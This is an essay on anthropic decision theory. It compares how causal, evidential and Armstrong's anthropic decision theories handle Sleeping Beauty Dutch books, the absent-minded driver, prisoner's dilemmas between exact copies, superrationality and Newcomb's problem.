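### Sure losses

Philosophers often test credences by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee her a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004, and Conitzer (2015) restates it in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if it landed heads. A causal halfer thinks every ticket is fairly priced, and a tiny discount would make her want them all. But together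 they lose her 5 however the coin lands, because she loses 15 and wins 10 on heads, and wins 15 and loses 10 twice on tails.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. He could take the same drug, sleep and wake on the same schedule, and offer his ticket whenever they are both awake.

An evidential halfer refuses the waking ticket because she expects to win 10 after heads and lose 20 after tails. An ADT agent refuses after the same calculation. The causal thirder refuses because she thinks the chance of heads is only one in three.

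The philosopher R. A. Briggs gave a general version of this result in 2010. As Conitzer sets it out, causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept a bet when

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

where N(w) is the number of times Beauty wakes in world w, X(w) is what one bet pays there, and P(w) is the halfer's probability for that world. The thirder gets the factor N(w) from her credences, while the evidential halfer gets it from assuming that she bets the same way every time. Briggs proved that anyone who bets by this rule is safe from Dutch books, provided that Beauty has the same information at every waking. The rule is also what ADT gives for an agent who serves a cause, since N(w) × X(w) is what the cause receives in w if all the linked agents bet.

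These bets don't show that a causal theorist has to be a thirder. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that being vulnerable to them makes a halfer irrational. A causal halfer has some reason to agree, because she already holds that two-boxers can end up poorer than one-boxers without choosing badly.

### When causal thirders do best

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) identifies a large class of bets on which the causal thirder does as well as anyone could. He calls a game additive if Beauty's actions don't change how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and if each action adds an amount to her total payout that doesn't depend on what she does at her other wakings. The coupon meets both conditions when all the money goes into one account.

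In any additive game, a causal thirder maximises her expected total as calculated *ex ante*, before the experiment begins. This follows because, on Sunday, each possible waking contributes to the expected total in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder who has just woken weights the possible wakings in the same proportions, so by choosing what looks best at each waking, she also chooses what is best overall.

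A halfer's weights are different, and Conitzer gives a case where they lower her expected winnings. Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. The causal halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But she wakes twice if the coin lands tails, so always pressing Right has an expected value on Sunday of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for always pressing Left.

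Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should go by her current beliefs and not by how things looked on Sunday. He considers a Beauty who gets her reward immediately, in chocolate, and doesn't care about any other day, so she has no reason to care about Sunday's calculation. Her betting should reveal her credences directly. A coupon that pays one chocolate if the coin landed tails is worth exactly her credence in tails, so halfers and thirders will disagree about its price for the same reason they disagree about her credence.

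Armstrong hoped that anthropic decision theory (ADT) would avoid the dispute between halfers and thirders. It does so for agents who share a goal, but not for selfish agents. For a selfish agent, Armstrong has to choose between two definitions of the self, which lead to the prices that a causal halfer and a causal thirder, respectively, would pay for the bet.

### A Dutch book with coloured rooms

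Briggs's proof assumes that every waking feels the same. Conitzer drops that assumption and builds a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room on Tuesday, Monday with a black room on Tuesday, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Since she wakes twice in every case, halfers and thirders should agree that these three possibilities are equally likely, so the chance that the other room is black is 2/3.

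Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers one for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. If she buys every ticket, her results are:

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
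| Tickets bought in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should buy the ticket offered beforehand, which costs 20 and is worth 21 on average. The causal theorist then refuses the ticket offered in a white room, because it costs 24 and she expects it to pay only ⅔ × 33 = 22. The evidential theorist reasons that white and black rooms are symmetrical, so if she buys in a white room, she would almost certainly buy in a black one too. Counting the profit from both tickets, she expects a net gain of ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts.

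Judged from Sunday, always buying the waking ticket has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. The evidential theorist goes wrong because waking in a white room rules out black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, one of the four equally likely pairs of rooms. Buying in black rooms only loses her money in that case, so she leaves out this loss while still counting the runs in which buying in a black room makes money.

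Whether an ADT agent avoids the sure loss has to be inferred from Armstrong's definitions, which seem to support different answers. Her decisions in white and black rooms look linked, since she has the same aims in both and faces mirror-image bets. Under the 2011 rule, she updates on what she observes, as anyone would with ordinary evidence. If she treats the white walls as ordinary evidence, she rules out black followed by grey and gives the other three cases 1/3 each. She then reaches the same answer as the evidential theorist, so she buys and takes the same sure loss.

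Beauty refuses to buy if she compares whole plans using Sunday's probabilities, because buying in both colours is worth −3. Armstrong's consistency principle requires her to refuse, since on Sunday she would want her later self to refuse in either colour, and her aims don't change overnight. So ADT avoids the loss if that principle overrides the 2011 instruction to update, but ADT then behaves like updateless decision theory. The agent's type in the earlier coupon example raised the same question about what counts as ordinary evidence, but here the answer determines whether Beauty loses money.

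She could also avoid the loss by refusing to link decisions made in rooms of different colours. Buying in a white room would then be worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, so she would refuse. Conitzer finds this defence of EDT highly unappealing. Beauty might know from a brain examination that a room's colour doesn't affect how she decides, and it would then be strange if her choice in a white room told her nothing about what she would choose in a black one.

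Some game theorists build the restriction into their definition of evidential reasoning anyway. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), an evidential agent considering a change assumes that she would make it wherever she has exactly the same information, but nowhere else. Using that definition, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same equilibria whenever a player never has the same information twice in one play of the game. Conitzer's Beauty never wakes twice in the same colour, so an evidential agent of this kind would refuse the ticket.

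The Dutch book doesn't depend on amnesia. Conitzer also describes a version without it, in which two psychological twins share an account, and one wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black rooms. If both are evidential decision theorists, they lose in the same way. He is less sure that a loss shared between two people proves either of them irrational, even though the twins want exactly the same thing.

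### The absent-minded driver

In additive games, Beauty's actions can't affect how often she has to choose. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a case where the agent's actions can. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, for 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, for 1. The exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

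If he has to settle on a single action, he should plan to keep driving, because always exiting means taking the first exit. But when he reaches an exit, he may think he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting would then be worth ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. He has learned nothing he didn't expect and wants the same things as before, yet he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan.

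He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him an average payoff of 4/3. But the conflict remains. He reaches the second exit only two-thirds as often as the first, so when he finds himself at an exit, the chance that it is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now reconsiders p for this exit and any that follow, he will maximise 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p). This gives p = 1/3 and an apparent payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to his plan. But a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1.

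The driver makes much the same mistake as the evidential thirder does with the coupon. His belief already gives weight to the second exit for the times he reaches it. He then counts the outcome there a second time, as a consequence of changing his policy at the first exit.

A causal theorist considers changing only what he does now, and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he exits, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Neither option is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find that the best plan is stable if the driver treats himself as a series of separate selves. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) draws on this result to show that CDT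 with a generalised form of thirder credences always permits the *ex ante* best policy in problems that depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies of her.

ADT gets to 2/3 without using the 0.6, because the driver chooses one value of p for both exits and maximises 4p − 3p². He must link his two selves' choices of probability rather than their actions, since two selves who randomise separately may act differently. Armstrong lists this puzzle among those he regards as Sleeping Beauty in another form, and ADT handles it in the same way.

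### When copies have to coordinate

CDT may permit worse policies as well as the best one. Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, which involves no coin, shows how. Beauty wakes three times without remembering the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

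Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button at both of the other wakings. Pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300 if that button is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. The causal theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100. An ADT agent compares pressing Left all three times with pressing Right all three times, so she presses Left and gets $200. If she can randomise, she does slightly better by pressing Right with a probability of about 15% at each waking, for an average of about $221.

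Nobody disputes Beauty's credences here, since each day should get 1/3. Conitzer concludes that a poor result doesn't show her credences are wrong. He then adds a biased coin that leads to this game 99% of the time, and otherwise to one that pays $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty who mistakenly reverses these odds will press Left and do better than one who has them right.

The difference between ADT and CDT is clearest in a case with two copies of an agent. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets £10 if both choose A, £1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. An ADT agent treats the two choices as linked, so she compares £10 with £1 and picks A.

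A causal agent has to estimate the probability r that her copy chooses A. Choosing A is worth 10r pounds to her, and choosing B is worth 1 − r, so B is better whenever r is below 1/11. If both copies expect B, both choose it. Their expectations are then correct, and neither could have gained by choosing differently on her own.

CDT doesn't require the copies to expect B. If they began with no idea what the other would do, and so set r at 1/2, they would value A at £5 and B at 50p. They would also have good reason to think that anyone in their position would notice the £10. But a pair who have somehow come to expect B do nothing wrong by CDT's standards, even though each knows that the other will do whatever she does.

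*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this for games in which players forget things they once knew. It defines a CDT equilibrium as a policy from which the player would not gain by deviating once. These equilibria are the points where the payoff satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. Those conditions concern only small changes to the policy, so a policy can satisfy them and still be far from the best.

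In the two-copy game, if each copy chooses A with probability q, each expects 10q² + (1 − q)² pounds. The policies q = 1 and q = 0 both pass the test, and are worth £10 and £1 respectively. The policy q = 1/11 also passes, because when the other copy chooses A with that probability, A and B have equal expected payoffs. This policy is worth about 91p, the lowest value for any q.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents and teams should judge their options by the effect on *ex ante* value, even though they can change only the decision in front of them. This gives the copies a goal, but the goal alone doesn't give a causal agent a reason to switch from B, because if only one copy switches to A, the *ex ante* value falls from £1 to nothing. ADT avoids B by letting Beauty consider both switches together.

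Armstrong's 2017 definition of a self-confirming linking has a small gap. It admits the restriction "we will both choose B" as well as "we will choose alike", because the first also comes true if both copies believe it. An ADT agent who adopted the narrower restriction could get only £1. To avoid this, she has to adopt the broader restriction, which holds for exact copies whatever they decide and leaves A available.

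## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In the coordination game, a causal agent chooses the better option if she expects her copy to choose it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, nothing she could believe about her copy would lead her to cooperate. The traditional story has two suspects in separate cells, each deciding whether to inform on the other. Suppose instead that two exact copies sit in identical rooms, that each can cooperate or defect, and that each cares only about her own winnings. A player's payoffs are:

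| | Her copy cooperates | Her copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| She defects | $5 | $1 |

If r is the probability that the copy cooperates, a causal agent values cooperating at 3r and defecting at 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + r more to her, which is between $1 and $2 whatever r is. Game theorists usually assume that the players know each other to be rational, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defecting doesn't need this assumption, because defecting pays more against either choice.

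An ADT agent treats the two choices as linked, so she compares $3 each for cooperating with $1 each for defecting, and cooperates. Armstrong gives this verdict and likens it to the way Beauty's two selves "cooperate" in buying coupons after tails. The case involves no coin, so the disagreement between halfers and thirders does not arise.

With the coupon, a selfish Beauty could ignore the link between her choice and her copy's because her copy's purchase brought her nothing. Here, if she cooperates, her copy's choice determines whether she gets $3 or nothing, so she has to decide how to treat the link even if she doesn't care what happens to her copy. Causal agents who cared about their combined winnings would cooperate without ADT, because cooperating raises the total from $5 to $6 if the other copy cooperates and from $2 to $5 if the other defects.

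The same is true of copies who care about their average winnings. For them, mutual cooperation is worth $3 and mutual defection $1, as for selfish copies, so Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details requires selfish copies to cooperate too. A causal theorist rejects that step, as she did with the coupon, because it leaves out the $5 that a selfish copy would get if it alone defected.

### Lewis's argument

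Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He began by changing the props. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000. If she leaves it, she gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Taking the thousand is the equivalent of defecting, and Lewis called it "ratting". Each prisoner's situation then comes down to three facts:

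1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

The first two facts are also true of the player in Newcomb's problem. The third differs in that she receives the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand.

Lewis closed this gap in stages. The prediction can come before, during, or after the player's choice, as long as her choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to believe a prediction. A machine could pay out according to a process whose result would *support* one, such as making a replica of the player, putting it in a replica of her situation, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica needn't be perfect, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice. The other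 prisoner is such a person, which brings back the third fact on the list.

An evidential theorist cooperates with an exact copy in both versions of the dilemma, but a less accurate replica can be enough. With Lewis's payoffs, she leaves the thousand if she thinks a match is only slightly more likely than not, as in Newcomb's problem. In the smaller dilemma, if the chance of a match is c whichever option she takes, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c), so she cooperates only if c exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

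Not everyone accepts that the two problems are the same. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Lewis allowed for part of this in a note, where he says that if the prisoners are too unlike each other, or too inclined to choose at random, evidential and causal theorists both recommend ratting. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that real dilemmas, such as those over trade barriers, usually recur between the same parties, and that a predictor has no stake in the outcome comparable to a prisoner's. The first point counts against Lewis's claim that everyday life is full of Newcomb problems, but it doesn't affect a single game between copies. The second seems irrelevant to the player's decision, which depends on what she will receive and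 how that is related to her choice.

A harder objection is that copies who are certain to match can never reach the $5 and $0 outcomes. That leaves only $3 or $1, which is hardly a dilemma. An ADT agent sees the choice in much this way. But a causal theorist keeps the other two outcomes to represent what she would have received by acting differently. She does the same in Newcomb's problem, where a perfect predictor would also rule out two of the four outcomes.

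The dilemma against a copy is therefore a Newcomb-style problem. It is also an anthropic problem, since neither player can tell which of the two she is. ADT gives the non-causal answer to at least one Newcomb-style problem, so payoffs and causal relations alone can't separate the problems it covers from those it leaves to classical decision theory. That answer doesn't seem to depend on the players' uncertainty about who they are. If each copy saw a different number on her door, she would know which one she was, but the number would give her no reason to choose differently. The copies' decisions should still be linked under Armstrong's definitions, as they were for the coupon agents who knew their own types.

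Lewis, by contrast, would defect even if the prisoners were certain to choose alike, and he regarded this as the same opinion as two-boxing. His argument makes it harder to justify cooperating with a copy while still taking both boxes. It doesn't quite rule that combination out, because the step of his argument that introduces a replica considers only forecasts made with one. Someone could take a replica's choice into account and ignore a forecast based on, say, a psychological profile, but she would have to explain why it matters how her choice comes to match the replica's or the forecast.

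### Superrationality

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, sent twenty friends a dilemma with the $3, $1, $5 and $0 payoffs. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reports that each friend had to give him a single letter, C or D, which would count as a move against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating. He decided that since his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Martin Gardner also defected, and complained that the problem was like Newcomb's paradox.

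Hofstadter had hoped that they would all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, every rational thinker will reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So rational players will either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, and each would rather have $57. He called players "superrational" if they take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers, and he acknowledged that this definition is recursive. Two such players couldn't do better by randomizing. If each cooperates with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

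He thought the argument held even if the other players' answers were already sealed in envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now expects to find 39 in the other children's envelopes, though she hasn't changed what they wrote. Similarly, a player who realizes that she should cooperate should conclude that the others have already realized it too.

His friends didn't all reason their way to the same answer, which shows how much this assumes about ordinary people. Exact copies will choose alike whether or not reason is universal. Armstrong thinks there are strong arguments for superrationality when identical agents know that they will decide alike, know that they know it, and so on. He is more cautious about agents who differ, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. Exact copies don't have that problem, since neither can gain at the other's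 expense while they follow the same strategy.

A causal theorist can agree that rational copies will choose alike and still defect. On her view, they will choose alike because both will defect. You can know that two copies will agree without knowing what they have reason to do, just as a child who knows that everyone will get the same answer to a division problem still has to do the division to find out whether it is 39 or 49. Hofstadter reaches cooperation by having the player compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection as if she were choosing between them, though he admits that telling her to take her pick is misleading.

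He called his solution "a benign circle of logic". In a postscript he was less confident, and wondered whether his faith in it was like believing that the sentence "This sentence is true" is true, when one could just as consistently believe it false. The logician Raymond Smullyan had said he would defect even against his own clone.

### What a common ancestor would want

Armstrong also argues for cooperation without assuming that the agents already reason in the same way. He imagines a magical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. If two agents are already in separate rooms, a causal agent has no reason to accept the brand, because accepting it wouldn't put it on the other agent and would only prevent her from defecting. But if the two have a common ancestor, Armstrong argues, that ancestor would want them both to accept every such brand they could get.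 Magical brands don't exist, but people may be able to commit themselves in advance or build machines that decide for them.

He is right about the ancestor, at least if she cares equally about both copies. If she binds them to cooperate, they get $6 in total, compared with $2 if both defect and $5 if only one does. Her decision causes what both copies do, so a causal theorist would advise her to bind them.

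Once the copies exist and nobody has bound them to cooperate, the causal theorist advises defecting instead. She says that what an ancestor would have wanted gives the agent no reason to cooperate now. Cooperating can't create a commitment that nobody made, and it costs the agent $1 or $2. Causal theorists say much the same about a player who faces Newcomb's boxes without having become a one-boxer before the prediction was made.

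This reply is stronger in the case of selfish copies than it was in Beauty's. Beauty wanted the same thing on Sunday and on Monday, so Armstrong's principle of consistency over time applied to her. The ancestor wants both copies to do well, but each copy cares only about herself, so a copy could accept the principle without exception and still defect. Copies made by an incubator might not have an ancestor, in which case the argument would depend on the wishes of someone who never existed.

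For selfish agents, Armstrong suggests thinking of his principle of irrelevant inside details as a kind of deal. All of them would benefit if everyone followed it, and each would want the others to do so. That is true of the copies, who would both rather have $3 than $1. But to a causal theorist, the deal is another prisoner's dilemma, because each copy would do better still by breaking it while the other kept it, and keeping it does nothing to make the other keep it.

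### Does linkage justify cooperating?

Armstrong could reply that exact copies don't need a deal, because their decisions are linked. But he remarked in 2011 that identical causal agents are generally not linked, which makes this reply harder to defend.

If provable agreement were enough for a link, two copies who both follow CDT would be linked, and under ADT's rule they should cooperate. But they could still ask why they should choose as if they controlled a match they can't influence, and the definition of a link doesn't answer that.

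If linked agents must also take the match into account when deciding, as the remark implies, an ADT theorist has no grounds to object when causal copies defect. Armstrong says it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal theorist, who wouldn't cooperate in return, and a causal theorist's copy is another causal theorist. On this reading, the advice to cooperate because of the link applies only to agents who already act on the match, so the link presupposes the non-causal choice it was meant to justify.

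The 2017 definition makes the circularity harder to see. It excludes some assumptions, such as the copies' belief that they will choose differently. If both believe this, each expects $5 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both defect and the belief turns out false. The definition allows the belief that they will choose alike, which leads both to cooperate and so turns out true. But it also allows the causal theorist's assumption that the choices are independent, as it did with the coupon, and that assumption leads both copies to defect.

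An ADT agent prefers the assumption that leads to $3, but this preference comes from comparing the case where both copies adopt it with the case where neither does. If only one copy adopted it, she would cooperate and get nothing, while the other would get $5. Choosing an assumption is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, and anyone who advises each copy to adopt the better assumption is already treating their two choices as one.

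None of this makes ADT incoherent. Two ADT agents who cooperate believe nothing false, and each gets $3. But ADT lacks an argument that would persuade someone who doesn't already count the match between the copies' choices as a reason to cooperate.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, argues from the physical facts. He imagines a deterministic universe whose two halves mirror each other, so that he has a double who does everything he does. To kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. He grants that he doesn't cause the second throw, but says he can ensure it, a relation he calls "quasi-causation". This relation would hold even if both doubles followed CDT. If Leslie is right, copies who follow CDT have a reason to cooperate whether or not they recognise it. Armstrong's remark about linkage does not give them such a reason.

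Leslie also tries to show what is wrong with the dominance argument by replacing the double with an actor who watches you and tries to press whichever button you press, but occasionally fails. Going by the table, it still seems that you should defect whatever the actor does, but defecting would be a blunder because he will probably defect too. Leslie thinks the argument fails for the same reason against a double, whose choice is no more independent of yours than the actor's is.

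A causal theorist agrees about the actor because your choice influences his. She uses dominance reasoning only where there is no such influence, and she will say that your choice doesn't influence your double's. Leslie's case depends on the claim that if he *were* to throw a stone, his double would throw one too. Lewis denies the corresponding claim about prisoners, holding that one prisoner's choice would make no difference to whether the other rats. He could still predict that if one copy cooperates, the other will. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?", Lewis describes one-boxers as people convinced by predictions of that sort, and replies that the player has no choice about whether the million is there.

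Exact copies make the causal position uncomfortable in a way that doesn't depend on linkage. If the copies are deterministic programs with the same input, a causal agent who varies her own choice while holding her copy's fixed has to imagine one program giving two different outputs. If she is almost sure that both will defect, and puts the probability r that her copy cooperates at 0.01, she values cooperating at 3 cents, although she can prove that anyone who cooperates in her position receives $3. She can reply that the 3 cents represents only what cooperating would bring her given what her copy is probably doing, and isn't a forecast of her winnings. But in most decisions the value an agent assigns to an act is also what she expects to get if she performs it, and someone who wants the two to be equal here has a reason to cooperate. The same reason would apply whenever a match was certain,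 including a match between her choice and the prediction of an infallible predictor who had made no copy of her.

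## Newcomb's problem: one box or two

Neither version of Armstrong's paper applies ADT to Newcomb's problem, so the verdicts below are derived from his definitions, and he might not accept them all. They depend on whether one starts from the limit he puts on the theory's scope, the 2011 definition of linked decisions, or the 2017 definition of a self-confirming linking. In every case the predictor is right 99% of the time and the prizes are still $1,000 and $1,000,000.

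### A verdict from a different theory

Armstrong's later post *ACDT* does recommend one box, but it uses a different theory, a modified form of CDT for an agent who isn't sure what causes what in her world. A causal theorist can draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Before choosing, she deletes the arrows that lead into her own decision. An ACDT agent does this too, but she then considers adding arrows from her decision to anything else in the diagram, including an earlier forecast. She keeps whichever diagram gives the most accurate predictions. If she has played Newcomb's game a few times and tried both options, she will have noticed that the million is there when she takes one box. She therefore draws an arrow from her choice to the forecast and takes one box.

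The same ACDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of herself because she has learned that they always choose alike. She cannot formalise the idea that they are identical. An ADT agent can cooperate the first time she meets her copy, but only if she has a reason to think that their decisions are linked. Because the two theories start from such different evidence, ACDT's answer doesn't carry over to ADT.

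A reader who commented on *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* listed ADT with functional decision theory and its predecessor, timeless decision theory (TDT), both of which recommend taking one box. This is weak evidence that ADT does too, because Armstrong wanted a theory that assumed less than related theories do.

### If the boxes are outside the theory

ADT applies only to anthropic problems, so it leaves the player's choice to classical decision theory. That doesn't settle whether she should take one box or two, because causal and evidential theorists both claim to maximise expected utility. In the introduction to the 2011 version, Armstrong presents the two theories as giving opposite answers about responsibility for one's copies, and he doesn't choose between the theories.

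An agent who falls back on EDT takes one box and cooperates with her copy. She counts the match in both problems, though she relies on a different theory for each. An agent who falls back on CDT also cooperates with her copy but takes both boxes, so she counts an uncaused match in one problem and ignores it in the other.

She also takes on CDT's existing difficulties. Yudkowsky describes a variant by Nick Bostrom in which the predictor sometimes fills the box before the player chooses and sometimes watches her choose and fills it afterwards, and the player can't tell which he is doing. A second predictor, who has never been wrong, tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will fill the box after she chooses, or she will take one box and he has already filled it. Under CDT, if she expects to take both, she should take one, because her choice will determine what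 he puts in the box. If she expects to take one, she should take both, because the contents are already fixed. CDT therefore gives her a reason to abandon whichever choice she expects to make, whereas an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

### What the player can prove

The 2011 definition requires provable agreement, but it doesn't require a problem to be anthropic. What the player can prove depends on how the predictor works, and the usual story specifies only that the predictor is reliable.

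Suppose that the agent is a deterministic program, and that the predictor runs an exact copy of it on a description of the boxes to see what it chooses. She might wonder whether she is that copy, which would make the problem anthropic. For now, assume she is sure that she isn't, although the copy will be equally sure and will be mistaken.

An exact run of the player's code would never give the wrong answer, so the 1% of errors must come from somewhere else. Perhaps a clerk who fills the boxes misreads the result one time in a hundred. The player can still prove that the copy will choose as she does, and the clerk's mistakes are ordinary uncertainty about what happens next. She acts as if she controlled both decisions, so, like the evidential theorist, she expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from two, and takes one box. Her decision is linked to the copy's choice, not to the predictor,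 who only reads off that choice. The copy must also be complete. If the predictor saved time by leaving out module M, the part of her code that tells her to reason from the match between the two choices, she couldn't prove that the shortened program would agree with her.

Now suppose the predictor is a psychologist who interviews each player, or a statistician who looks up how similar people have chosen. A player may be 99% confident in the forecast, but she can't prove it will be right, and no other agent is working through her decision. The choice d in ADT's formula then stands only for her own act. Like a causal theorist, she assigns the same probability to the million being there for both options, so she takes both boxes.

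An evidential theorist might say that the probability of the million should depend on which act the agent is considering. This dependence would turn ADT into EDT whenever there was no copy. It would also make the definition of a link pointless, because the conditional probabilities would already reflect any match between two agents, linked or not.

The demand for proof makes these verdicts sensitive to where errors occur. If the clerk reads perfectly but the machine running the copy gives the wrong output one time in a hundred, the player's prospects are exactly what they were before. Yet she can no longer prove that the copy's output will match her own, so on a strict reading she has no link and should take both boxes. Armstrong probably did not want the answer to depend on whether the machine or the clerk makes the mistakes.

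One of his 2011 axioms also seems to conflict with the verdict about the psychologist. It implies that an agent who has the same knowledge and preferences at two times will never give up anything of value to change what her later self would do. Consider a player on the morning before her interview. If she expects to take both boxes, her expected winnings are $11,000. Making sure that she takes only one would raise them to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to do that. She satisfies the axiom only if she is already going to take one box. By the time she chooses, she has learned only that the interview is over, which she knew would happen.

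When the psychologist hasn't yet met the agent, the 2011 axiom favours taking one box, while the 2011 rule favours taking both. The corresponding 2017 principle avoids this conflict because it covers only anthropic situations and so doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem.

### Could the predictor accept a linking?

Under the 2017 definition, the player needs a partner who would accept the same linking. If the predictor runs a copy of her program, that copy is such a partner. Both can adopt the linking "we will choose alike", and both then choose one box, which makes the linking true.

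If the predictor is a psychologist, he is the only other agent the chooser might link with. The restriction would be that he fills the box if and only if she takes one box. The definition doesn't mention timing, so he isn't excluded for having already moved. Similarly, when Beauty buys a coupon on Tuesday, she treats the purchase as linked with the one she made on Monday.

The predictor is excluded because he doesn't use linkings in deciding what to do. He fills the box if he predicts that the agent will take one box, and he would follow this rule whatever he believed about linkings. He is in the same position as the stranger who picks up the banknote.

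The psychologist also has nothing to gain from the outcome, and giving him a stake wouldn't necessarily make him a suitable partner. Suppose he earns a bonus for every correct forecast. If he simply assumed that his forecast would match her choice, he would expect the bonus whether he forecast one box or two, so the assumption wouldn't help him decide. He would still have to find out about her, because that is what makes his forecasts accurate.

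The predictor could be a partner if he also enjoyed seeing players get rich. If he and the player both assumed that their choices would match, he would prefer to fill the box and she would prefer to take only that box, so their choices would match. He wouldn't need to interview her, but each would need to know that the other was an ADT agent. The two would be cooperating, as ADT agents do in the prisoner's dilemma, and his skill at forecasting would no longer matter.

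The table gives the verdicts for four predictors, all of them 99% accurate.

| How the predictor works | Outside ADT, EDT decides | Outside ADT, CDT decides | 2011 definition | 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her exact program, but a clerk makes errors | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Runs her program on a machine that makes errors | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, read strictly | Two boxes, read strictly |
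| Interviews her | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Uses statistics about similar people | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |

The faulty machine is also a problem for the 2017 definition, because "we will choose alike" comes true only 99% of the time. Armstrong recognised that some restrictions are self-confirming only with a certain probability, but left them for later work, as he had done with probabilistic links in 2011.

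### A gene in place of the predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares present the smoking lesion problem alongside Newcomb's. It resembles a case in which a statistician bases his forecasts on a single gene, except that there is no statistician and the gene does the damage itself. Smoking is harmless in this problem, but a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer. Yudkowsky prefers the version with chewing gum and throat abscesses, because smoking causes cancer in real life and people tend to answer such puzzles from what they already know.

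We can compare the smoking version with Newcomb's problem by giving it the same numbers. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. The chance that a person has the gene is 99% if she smokes and 1% if she abstains.

| | She lacks the gene | She has the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
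| Smoke | $1,000 | −$999,000 |

Adding $1,000,000 to every entry turns this into the table for Newcomb's boxes, with abstaining in place of one-boxing. An evidential theorist who uses the stated probabilities values abstaining at −$10,000 and smoking at −$989,000, so she abstains. The $979,000 difference is the same as before. A causal theorist smokes, because smoking is worth $1,000 more whether or not she has the gene.

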